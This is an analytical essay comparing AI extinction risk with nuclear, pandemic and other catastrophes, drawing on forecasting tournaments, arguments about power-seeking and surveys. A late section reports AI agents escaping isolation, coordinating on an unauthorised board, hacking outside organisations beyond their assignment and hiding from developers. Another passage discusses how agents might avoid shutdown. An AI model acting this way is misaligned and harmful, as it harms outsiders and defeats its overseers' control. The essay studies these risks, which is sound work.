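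Jedlička is right that neither scenario gives enough weight to resistance, but he overstates how completely they ignore it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because companies would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That explanation is most convincing late in the process, when workers have lost their bargaining power. Early on, hundreds of millions of people would still have jobs to defend and votes to use. Their opposition might not make the world safer, though. Jedlička himself expects it could lead to serious social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity".

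The scenario also depends on AI eventually outperforming people at almost everything, even though Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that it will improve suddenly. Sceptics of superintelligence who doubt that AI will become that capable have as much reason to reject gradual disempowerment as to reject a takeover.

### Resilience without superintelligence

In October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that warnings about extinction are sincere but wrong. But they agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They think AI amplifies weaknesses that societies already have, so repairing those weaknesses makes sense whatever one believes about superintelligence.

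Pandemics are their best-known example. A 2019 report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At that price, preparing the whole world for a century would cost roughly $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion. If one such pandemic came in that time and preparation halved the damage, it would save 25 to 40 million lives and, in a $100 trillion economy, around $2.5 trillion, which is more than the preparation would cost.

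Since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to improve pandemic preparedness, but governments have not made most of the changes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparedness.

Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because its researchers rarely model catastrophes at all. The insurance market Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, since the losses could exceed what insurers can pay. Five years earlier, Narayanan was teaching students that cascading failures could take down almost the whole internet for a long time. When Amodei said that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet, Narayanan and Kapoor found the wording somewhat exaggerated but thought the possibility deserved study.

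A government concerned about catastrophes short of extinction might fund preparations to keep hospitals, banks and water companies working through several weeks without the internet. An agenda limited to preventing extinction would leave that project out, because humanity would survive the outage.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value calculations for problems such as engineered pathogens but reject extending them to longtermism and AI existential risk. They also object to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as a problem for alignment researchers to solve, since even a perfectly aligned chatbot would not give a country more hospital beds or better vaccines.

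In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper on their earlier blog, AI Snake Oil, they had already made resilience their "overarching approach to catastrophic risks". They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that investing in resilience restricts liberty less than limiting what AI companies may release. Such limits fall on firms that haven't harmed anyone and take useful tools away from the public.

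An AI safety movement built on this programme wouldn't need its members to believe in superintelligence, and it might be much larger. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also calls for a broader base, and describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office that drew at most a couple of hundred people.

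How far resilience can replace work on superintelligence depends mostly on timing. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political theorist Yascha Mounk that he is glad people study existential threats, but that many bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades. If AI systems soon do most AI research, some of those bottlenecks could disappear, and governments might have only a few years to prepare. Stockpiles and spare networks would also do little against a superintelligence that could plan around them.

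The history of pandemic policy is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Eleven panels gave governments sober warnings based on good evidence, but achieved very little. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the summer's hacks by swarms of AI agents received far less public attention than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning that AI could cause extinction. They blame a distorted media environment. A campaigner could instead conclude that fear of extinction gets people to listen, but would still have to show that it also gets them to build better defences.

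### What AI safety researchers already study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the common assumption that AI safety mainly means preventing extinction. They searched two large scholarly databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and with terms for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers to find work the search had missed. This produced 2,783 papers, and 383 remained after they removed those that weren't mainly about AI, weren't motivated by safety or applied only to one narrow use.

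The papers were sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes when its data contain errors. Other groups covered deliberate attacks on AI systems and the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that roughly two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk.

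Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs to the same tradition as safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power. But their method made this result likely. Searching for the word "robust" brings in many ordinary machine learning papers, while much of the work on superintelligence appears in places they didn't search, such as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and companies' publications. They acknowledge these gaps, and that their search ended on 1 November 2023. Their review is good evidence that researchers publishing peer-reviewed work had a broad view of safety at that time. It doesn't show what the best-funded organisations work on now, or how much money each type of risk receives.

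Kasirzadeh wants engineers to report AI near misses to a confidential database like the one used in aviation. A hospital could report that its software nearly recommended a fatal dose, and other hospitals could check for the same fault. Most of these reports would be of little use to funders who cared only about extinction, but lawmakers could act on them without first agreeing about superintelligence.

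That kind of learning works because most failures leave someone to learn from them. Aircraft became safer over decades because investigators studied each crash and changed the rules. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could investigate. Kasirzadeh replies that standards for ordinary systems can develop into standards for more capable ones, as early aircraft inspections did. This is plausible if dangerous systems give some warning first, but much less plausible if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

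The two sides could still work together on much of this. Bristow and colleagues point out that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study alignment already support many of the same policies. Both groups also worry that mistakes designed into AI now will be harder to reverse later. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable.

### Making a surviving future better

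MacAskill told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that the basic idea of effective altruism is uncontroversial and that the real questions are about what follows from it, such as which causes to choose. MacAskill is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI. In his 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*, he argues that longtermists have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future will be if it does.

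In this argument, the expected value of the future is S × F, where S is the chance that we survive and F is the value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best future we could achieve. If S is 80% and F is 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

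Nobody could do either completely, so it is fairer to compare small improvements. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the expected value, and raising F by one point adds 0.8. Work on the quality of the future is therefore better if raising F by a point takes less than eight times the resources needed to raise S by a point. If F were already 80%, a one-point gain in either would be equally valuable. So the case for this work depends heavily on the belief that the future will probably be much worse than it could be.

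MacAskill believes this because a rich and peaceful civilisation could still make an enormous moral mistake. It might create vast numbers of conscious digital minds and treat them badly. He also thinks that people alive now could affect the outcome for a very long time, since AI might let a government make its institutions permanent. Automated soldiers, which also worry Kulveit and colleagues, would never grow old or join a revolution. Forethought therefore also studies how a small group could use AI to seize power. One possible project is to design military AI that refuses to take part in a coup. An agenda focused only on extinction would leave this out, because people can survive under a dictatorship.

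In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They expect this to bring several problems at once, including new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, disputes over resources in space and the question of what we owe to digital minds. They don't think we can leave all of these for an aligned superintelligence to solve, since some would arrive first and early decisions could be hard to undo.

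The history of nuclear weapons suggests how difficult this would be. The treaty to limit their spread opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. If technology moved ten times as fast, the same technical change would take a little over two years, but diplomats would still need time to negotiate. Preparing early would help, though much of the effort would be wasted if AI's effects took decades to arrive, as Narayanan expects.

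*Better Futures* also faces a version of Cremer and Kemp's complaint that longtermists mix the study of catastrophe with their own ideals. To estimate F, we have to say what the best future would be like. If it contains 10^32 happy lives across space, then ten billion people living well on Earth for a million years would score almost nothing. Someone who thinks that this future on Earth would be a great success will get a very different value for F, and so different priorities. Almost everyone can agree that extinction would be bad, but there is much less agreement about which futures would fall far short of the best if humanity survives.

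### Institutions for people not yet born

An older approach leaves more of these judgments to politics. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), MacAskill and the philosopher Tyler John propose government institutes that study long-term trends, assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, and citizens' assemblies that consider the interests of future generations. They also discuss giving future people their own legislative chamber.

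Some countries have tried weaker versions. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could comment on bills. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations, then reduced the office to a deputy's post in 2012. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a commissioner advises them and reviews their work.

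A commissioner could investigate whether a pension system or a plan for storing nuclear waste was unfair to later generations. Neither threatens human extinction, so a funder concerned only with extinction would not pay for the investigation. The office could also examine AI without having to make it the top priority.

But future people can't vote for such an office or defend it, and the people who can may find it inconvenient. The Israeli and Hungarian offices did not last in their original form. A more powerful office would be harder to ignore but also harder to justify, because nobody can ask people in the year 3000 what they want. Their representative would have to guess, and two sincere representatives might disagree about whether faster technological progress would help or harm them. The Welsh model avoids some of this difficulty by dealing mostly with needs that are easy to foresee,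 such as clean air and good health, so it has less to offer longtermists concerned with the next million years.

### More causes, or more AI problems

We can judge how much these proposals widen the agenda by asking which projects would still be worth funding if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

| Project | Value if AI stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Regulators sharing data on AI's combined harms | Some, for systems already in use |
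| Statistics on AI's share of GDP | Some, while companies go on adopting existing systems |
| Essential services that can run without the internet | Nearly unchanged |
| A database of AI near misses | Some, for systems already in use |
| Military AI that refuses to take part in a coup | Small |
| A commissioner for future generations | Nearly unchanged |

By this test, only the work on resilience and the institutions for future people add much to the list of causes. The other projects mostly cover more AI problems, so a foundation could fund all of them and still spend nothing on volcanic winters or crop failures. That isn't a reason to reject them, but funding them wouldn't answer the objection that AI already gets too much attention.

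Widening the definition of AI risk can make AI look more important even when the danger has not changed. Ord puts the risk from pandemics at one in 30 and the risk from AI at one in ten. Suppose that half of the pandemic risk involves someone using AI to design a pathogen, and that we count this half as AI risk instead. The AI risk rises to 11.7% and the pandemic risk falls to 1.7%, so AI now looks seven times as dangerous as pandemics instead of three times. The total risk is the same, and vaccines and disease surveillance would prevent just as many deaths as before. Anyone who compares AI with other threats therefore has to say first which disasters count as AI disasters.

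## How likely an AI catastrophe is compared with others

To compare AI with other threats, we need people to estimate the risk from each using the same definitions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to collect such estimates. Participants made their last forecasts that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

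### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions. The other 80 were experts, including about 30 in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons.

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Then they joined teams, argued with one another and revised their numbers. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring. Hadshar explains in an overview written with the institute that participants gave their own estimates and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got higher scores. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

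They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median chance of each by 2100. It combines Hadshar's figures with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a post by Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

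| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

In every row except the last, the experts are specialists in the danger concerned, so the expert figures for different dangers come from different people. The figures for pathogens are especially unreliable, because only seven biology specialists answered the final survey. Participants also answered the pathogen questions without debating them, because the organisers kept those questions out of the main tournament. Its funders feared that a detailed discussion might give someone dangerous ideas.

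The superforecasters ranked pathogens below AI and nuclear weapons, whereas Ord had rated pandemics far above nuclear war. The tournament had no question about climate change as a cause of catastrophe or extinction, so it can't show whether longtermists give warming too little weight.

On AI, the more sceptical teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to spend the effort hunting them down, and people would defend themselves. The more worried teams answered that an AI could use pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and that it might need to succeed only once. On nuclear weapons, the teams disagreed most about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a long winter. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that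 four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's views.

### Choosing between AI and nuclear war

By the superforecasters' median estimates, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, but nuclear weapons are about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. One way to judge which is the greater danger is to calculate the minimum expected number of deaths from each.

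1. Assume that the population stays at eight billion and that extinction kills everyone. The expected deaths from extinction are 0.38% of eight billion, or 30.4 million, for AI and 0.074% of eight billion, or 5.9 million, for nuclear weapons.
2. Assume that every extinction also counts as a catastrophe. Subtracting extinction from the chance of catastrophe leaves 1.75% for an AI catastrophe with survivors and 3.93% for a nuclear one.
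3. A catastrophe with survivors kills at least 800 million people. That adds 14 million expected deaths for AI and 31.4 million for nuclear weapons.
4. The totals are about 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear weapons.

AI ranks slightly ahead of nuclear weapons only because we assumed that disasters with survivors kill no more people than the definition requires. If they killed more than about 14% of humanity on average, nuclear weapons would rank first. Shulman and Thornley expect a war between the United States and Russia to kill billions, so someone who counts only deaths among people now alive should probably rank nuclear war first on these figures. Counting 20 trillion future people as well would put AI first by a wide margin.

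| What we count | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Chance that more than 10% of people die | 2.13% | 4% |
| Expected deaths, if disasters with survivors kill 10% | 44 million | 37 million |
| Expected deaths, if disasters with survivors kill 20% | 58 million | 69 million |
| Expected losses, including 20 trillion future lives | 76 billion | 15 billion |

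The calculation treats medians from separate questions as if they were one person's opinions, so small differences between the totals mean little. But it shows that two people can agree on every probability and still rank the dangers differently if they define the worst outcome differently.

The definition matters less if we use the specialists' medians, because AI then ranks first for both extinction and catastrophe. Its minimum expected deaths are also about three times as high, at 312 million against 104 million. So the ranking depends on whether we trust AI specialists or superforecasters more, as well as on the definition.

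When the organisers also asked participants to allocate an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. In the final survey, superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. They gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought AI should get less money than nuclear risk overall but was underfunded at the time.

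### Why the numbers are weak

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened before. That rate is zero for a nuclear catastrophe as the tournament defined it. Some participants counted the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two relevant events in 77 years, and one team said the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

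Some participants used the "rule of three" to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. If something has not occurred in n years, we can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. For 77 years, the upper limit is 3.9% a year, which would compound to about 96% from 2022 to 2100. The historical record therefore fits almost any estimate from nearly zero to near certainty, and the forecasters' 4% comes mostly from their judgment about politics and weapons.

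Forecasters can estimate the risk of a plague by adjusting its historical rate, but AI has no comparable record. Historical rates suggest a 20–24% chance that a natural pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. Superforecasters put the chance at 3.6% because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to reduce the risk.

People's estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was smaller among the tournament's participants, because experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could change the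 comparison, because the extinction estimates for AI and nuclear weapons differ only by a factor of five.

The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who think the danger is negligible may have been less willing to spend months on it. This selection probably raised the experts' medians, though it isn't clear by how much. People who take a danger seriously are also more likely to become experts in it.

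Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well someone knows the other participants' opinions, favoured low estimates. The five AI specialists who best predicted other people's answers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the chance of extinction from AI, against 3% for AI specialists in general, though five people is a tiny group. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have talked to for years.

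A median can hide wide disagreement. If five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 10%, the median is 0.4% but the mean is 2.5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is also close to 0.4%, but it falls to zero if a single person answers zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, leaves the zeros out of all its averages.

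The dangers also depend on one another, and participants named the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk as a major uncertainty. Separate estimates can therefore count a disaster twice or miss it. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, yet they put the risk from all causes at 1%. Medians needn't add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that many superforecasters had other causes or combinations of causes in mind.

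Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement over AI may therefore reflect different views of how dangerous the world is in general, and that part is little help in deciding which danger to put first.

Later forecasts of nuclear war show how unstable such numbers can be. Tetlock and his co-authors (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. But superforecasters in the earlier tournament had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The larger disaster should be less likely than the smaller one, and five more years can't plausibly explain the difference. The two groups of superforecasters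 must have had quite different views, or the questions led them to think in different ways.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that if humanity survives until 2100, we still won't know whether the people who put the risk at 3% or those who put it at 0.4% were right. The probability of survival is 97% on the first estimate and 99.6% on the second, so someone who now thinks the two equally likely to be right should, after surviving, be only 50.7% confident in the lower one.

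People who refuse to state a probability still have to guess at one when they decide what to do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which hawks wanted whatever was most likely to force the Soviet missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, and doves wanted whatever made nuclear war least likely. Both groups had to judge how likely war was before they could choose a policy.

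### What forecasters have learned since

By 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and AI specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

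This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but it doesn't show that the AI will be deadly. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if someone built AGI by 2070. A person who shared those views but became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 should raise their estimate more than fourfold. AI would then be about 13 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, instead of five times.

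The specialists' success in forecasting AI doesn't mean we should adopt their estimates of extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about clean energy. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

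The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since 2025. Its *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because one question asked people to predict what other panellists would conclude, and the answers are easily mistaken for people's own opinions.

In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported newer forecasts of AGI, demandingly defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical job. Experts gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel may still be too cautious, since the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) said that recent test results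 suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round of the panel, which reused the tournament's threshold of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It asked about such a catastrophe first from any source and then directly from AI. Asking the same people both questions improves on the tournament's expert columns because it shows how much of the total danger each person attributes to AI.

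Other recent surveys use lower thresholds for catastrophe, so their numbers look more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk, from discrimination to systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%. Progress in AI since then may explain some of the difference, but the MIT study also used a much lower threshold.

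The MIT figures also show why it matters whether risks are independent. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all had the same cause and happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. We can't tell from separate estimates which case is closer to the truth.

### Whether a capable AI would seek power

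Much of the fear of extinction rests on the idea that an advanced AI would try to take power from people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has given a good enough reason to believe this. He starts with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which can be put in six steps.

1. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents.
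2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps usually rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all want it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but says it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue it by any means. He could use more money, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI agents want power so much that they would accept humanity being permanently disempowered to get it.

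Supporters of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that such examples usually involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is fairly weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act badly when it is working towards a score.

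Others have tried to prove the point mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places to stay. If we assign four different rewards to these four outcomes in every possible order, the highest reward is in the room three-quarters of the time.

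Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 30 states, it would contain the best reward in 30 of every 33 cases. By the same counting argument, most agents would then go to Dreamland and stay there, so the danger would be easy to remove. If we think a clever agent would see through this trick, we shouldn't trust the argument about shutdown either.

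He adds that we can't infer how likely training is to produce bad values from how many bad values are possible. There are many ways to harm an old woman and only one way to help her across the street, but that doesn't make an ordinary person likely to harm her. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it leaves open the empirical question of how reliably developers can train good values into AI.

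Thorstad argues that if the main reasons for ranking AI first among existential risks are weak, reducing existential risk looks less important, and work on poverty, global health or climate change looks more attractive by comparison.

How much more attractive other causes become depends on how far someone's confidence in the AI argument falls. Carlsmith gave the first four steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14%, and he put the final risk at 5%. If Thorstad persuades a reader to halve the third and fourth probabilities, the risk falls to 1.25%, which is still far above the superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons. If the reader cuts each of them to a tenth, the risk falls to 0.05%, just below the nuclear estimate. These estimates cover slightly different outcomes and periods, but they suggest that mild doubts about power-seeking aren't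 enough to change the order. Thorstad's argument also doesn't affect the danger that people will misuse AI, or that they will gradually lose influence without any AI seeking power.

### AI agents that attacked real organisations

Since July 2026, the evidence has included a real attack as well as experiments with agents that collect keys. That month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could break into computer systems. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

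Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

The British government's AI Security Institute has measured similar behaviour in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so we can't infer from these rates how often the public version would behave this way.

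These incidents are strong evidence that developers can lose control of agents they are already using. The barriers separating OpenAI's agents from each other and from the outside world failed. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had announced the breach four days earlier. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

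The incidents also weaken one of Thorstad's replies. METR thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. If so, very capable language models harmed outsiders in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Thorstad associates that kind of failure with much simpler systems, but these models could presumably have explained why breaking into another company was wrong.

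METR's explanation also limits what we can infer about extinction. Agents trying to understand a scoring program aren't necessarily trying to rule anyone, and their test rewarded hacking. The attack provides no evidence about the obstacles to extinction that sceptical forecasters emphasised, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places. The incidents are more relevant to disasters that leave survivors, such as a long failure of power grids or hospitals, though even these would have to be extraordinarily severe to kill a tenth of humanity.

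Forecasters had a similar problem with nuclear near misses. Some listed the false alarms of the Cold War and estimated how likely each was to have led to war, but they disagreed about which incidents to include and how dangerous each was. Estimating the risk from AI agents is even harder, because nobody has seen the later stages of an AI takeover, whereas we know roughly what happens after someone launches a nuclear missile.

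How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they were. Someone might give extinction from AI a 3% chance, and think such incidents were 90% likely by now if AI will cause extinction and 60% likely if it won't. Their estimate should then rise only to about 4.4%. If they thought the incidents were just 10% likely without extinction, it should rise to about 22%. So people who had expected agents to stay within their instructions have much more reason to reconsider than people who had expected frequent security failures but doubted they would lead to extinction. The second group would find it harder to explain agents that hid from their developers to keep power after a test had ended.

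## Whether attention and money for AI displace work on other risks

Someone can accept that AI is the most likely cause of human extinction and still object to the attention it gets, if that attention leaves us less prepared for a pandemic or a nuclear war. Price cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics complained that people who fear AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". This could be true of the public, donors or researchers, and each claim needs different evidence.

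| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Talk about AI distracts the public | People who hear warnings about AI care less about other dangers than similar people who don't hear them |
| Grants for AI replace other grants | Donors turn down projects on other risks that they would have funded if AI hadn't worried them |
| AI draws away talent and research | People leave other fields for AI, or choose AI over them, and nobody takes their place |

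Higher spending on AI doesn't establish any of these claims. Donors might be giving more in total, and some people entering AI safety might otherwise have worked in banking.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They gave different people different things to read to find out whether stories about AI destroying humanity make people worry less about the harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

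They divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

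The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause various harms or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm was with how serious it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about probability and seriousness separately, and in June they asked another 4,800 Americans all three questions.

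The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of AI's present harms.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
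| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these numbers is negative, although they should all be negative if extinction stories were a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of the 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the only clearly significant change in the table was the 0.18-point rise in February.

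The fall of 0.42 points in May only just missed the corrected threshold, but the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. Weighting the two results by the number of participants gives an average fall of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A distraction effect of that size could exist without making much practical difference.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, uses the result to support a general rule that worrying about one danger seldom makes people worry less about another. The rule is plausible for dangers from the same technology, because someone who comes to believe that AI is powerful enough to end civilisation may also find it easier to believe that it will take her job. It is less obvious for unrelated dangers, since reading about superintelligence gives people no reason to think about crop failures.

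The experiments don't test the effect on concern about climate change or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important they thought other societal issues were, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a participant can give every danger the highest rating. Space on a newspaper's front page is limited, so a story about AI takes the place of another story. An experiment in which everyone reads assigned headlines can't detect what readers would have seen instead. It also doesn't measure the effect of several years of such coverage, or how governments and donors behave.

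In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present ones.

Extinction stories may also not hold the public's attention for long enough to displace much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a campaign group, a communications agency and a think tank, argue that such stories have not led to sustained public action. They think people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the scenario with their own lives. They say concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The Gallup polls that Narayanan and Kapoor cite fit this account, because too few people name AI as the most important issue for it to have pushed many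 others off the top of the list.

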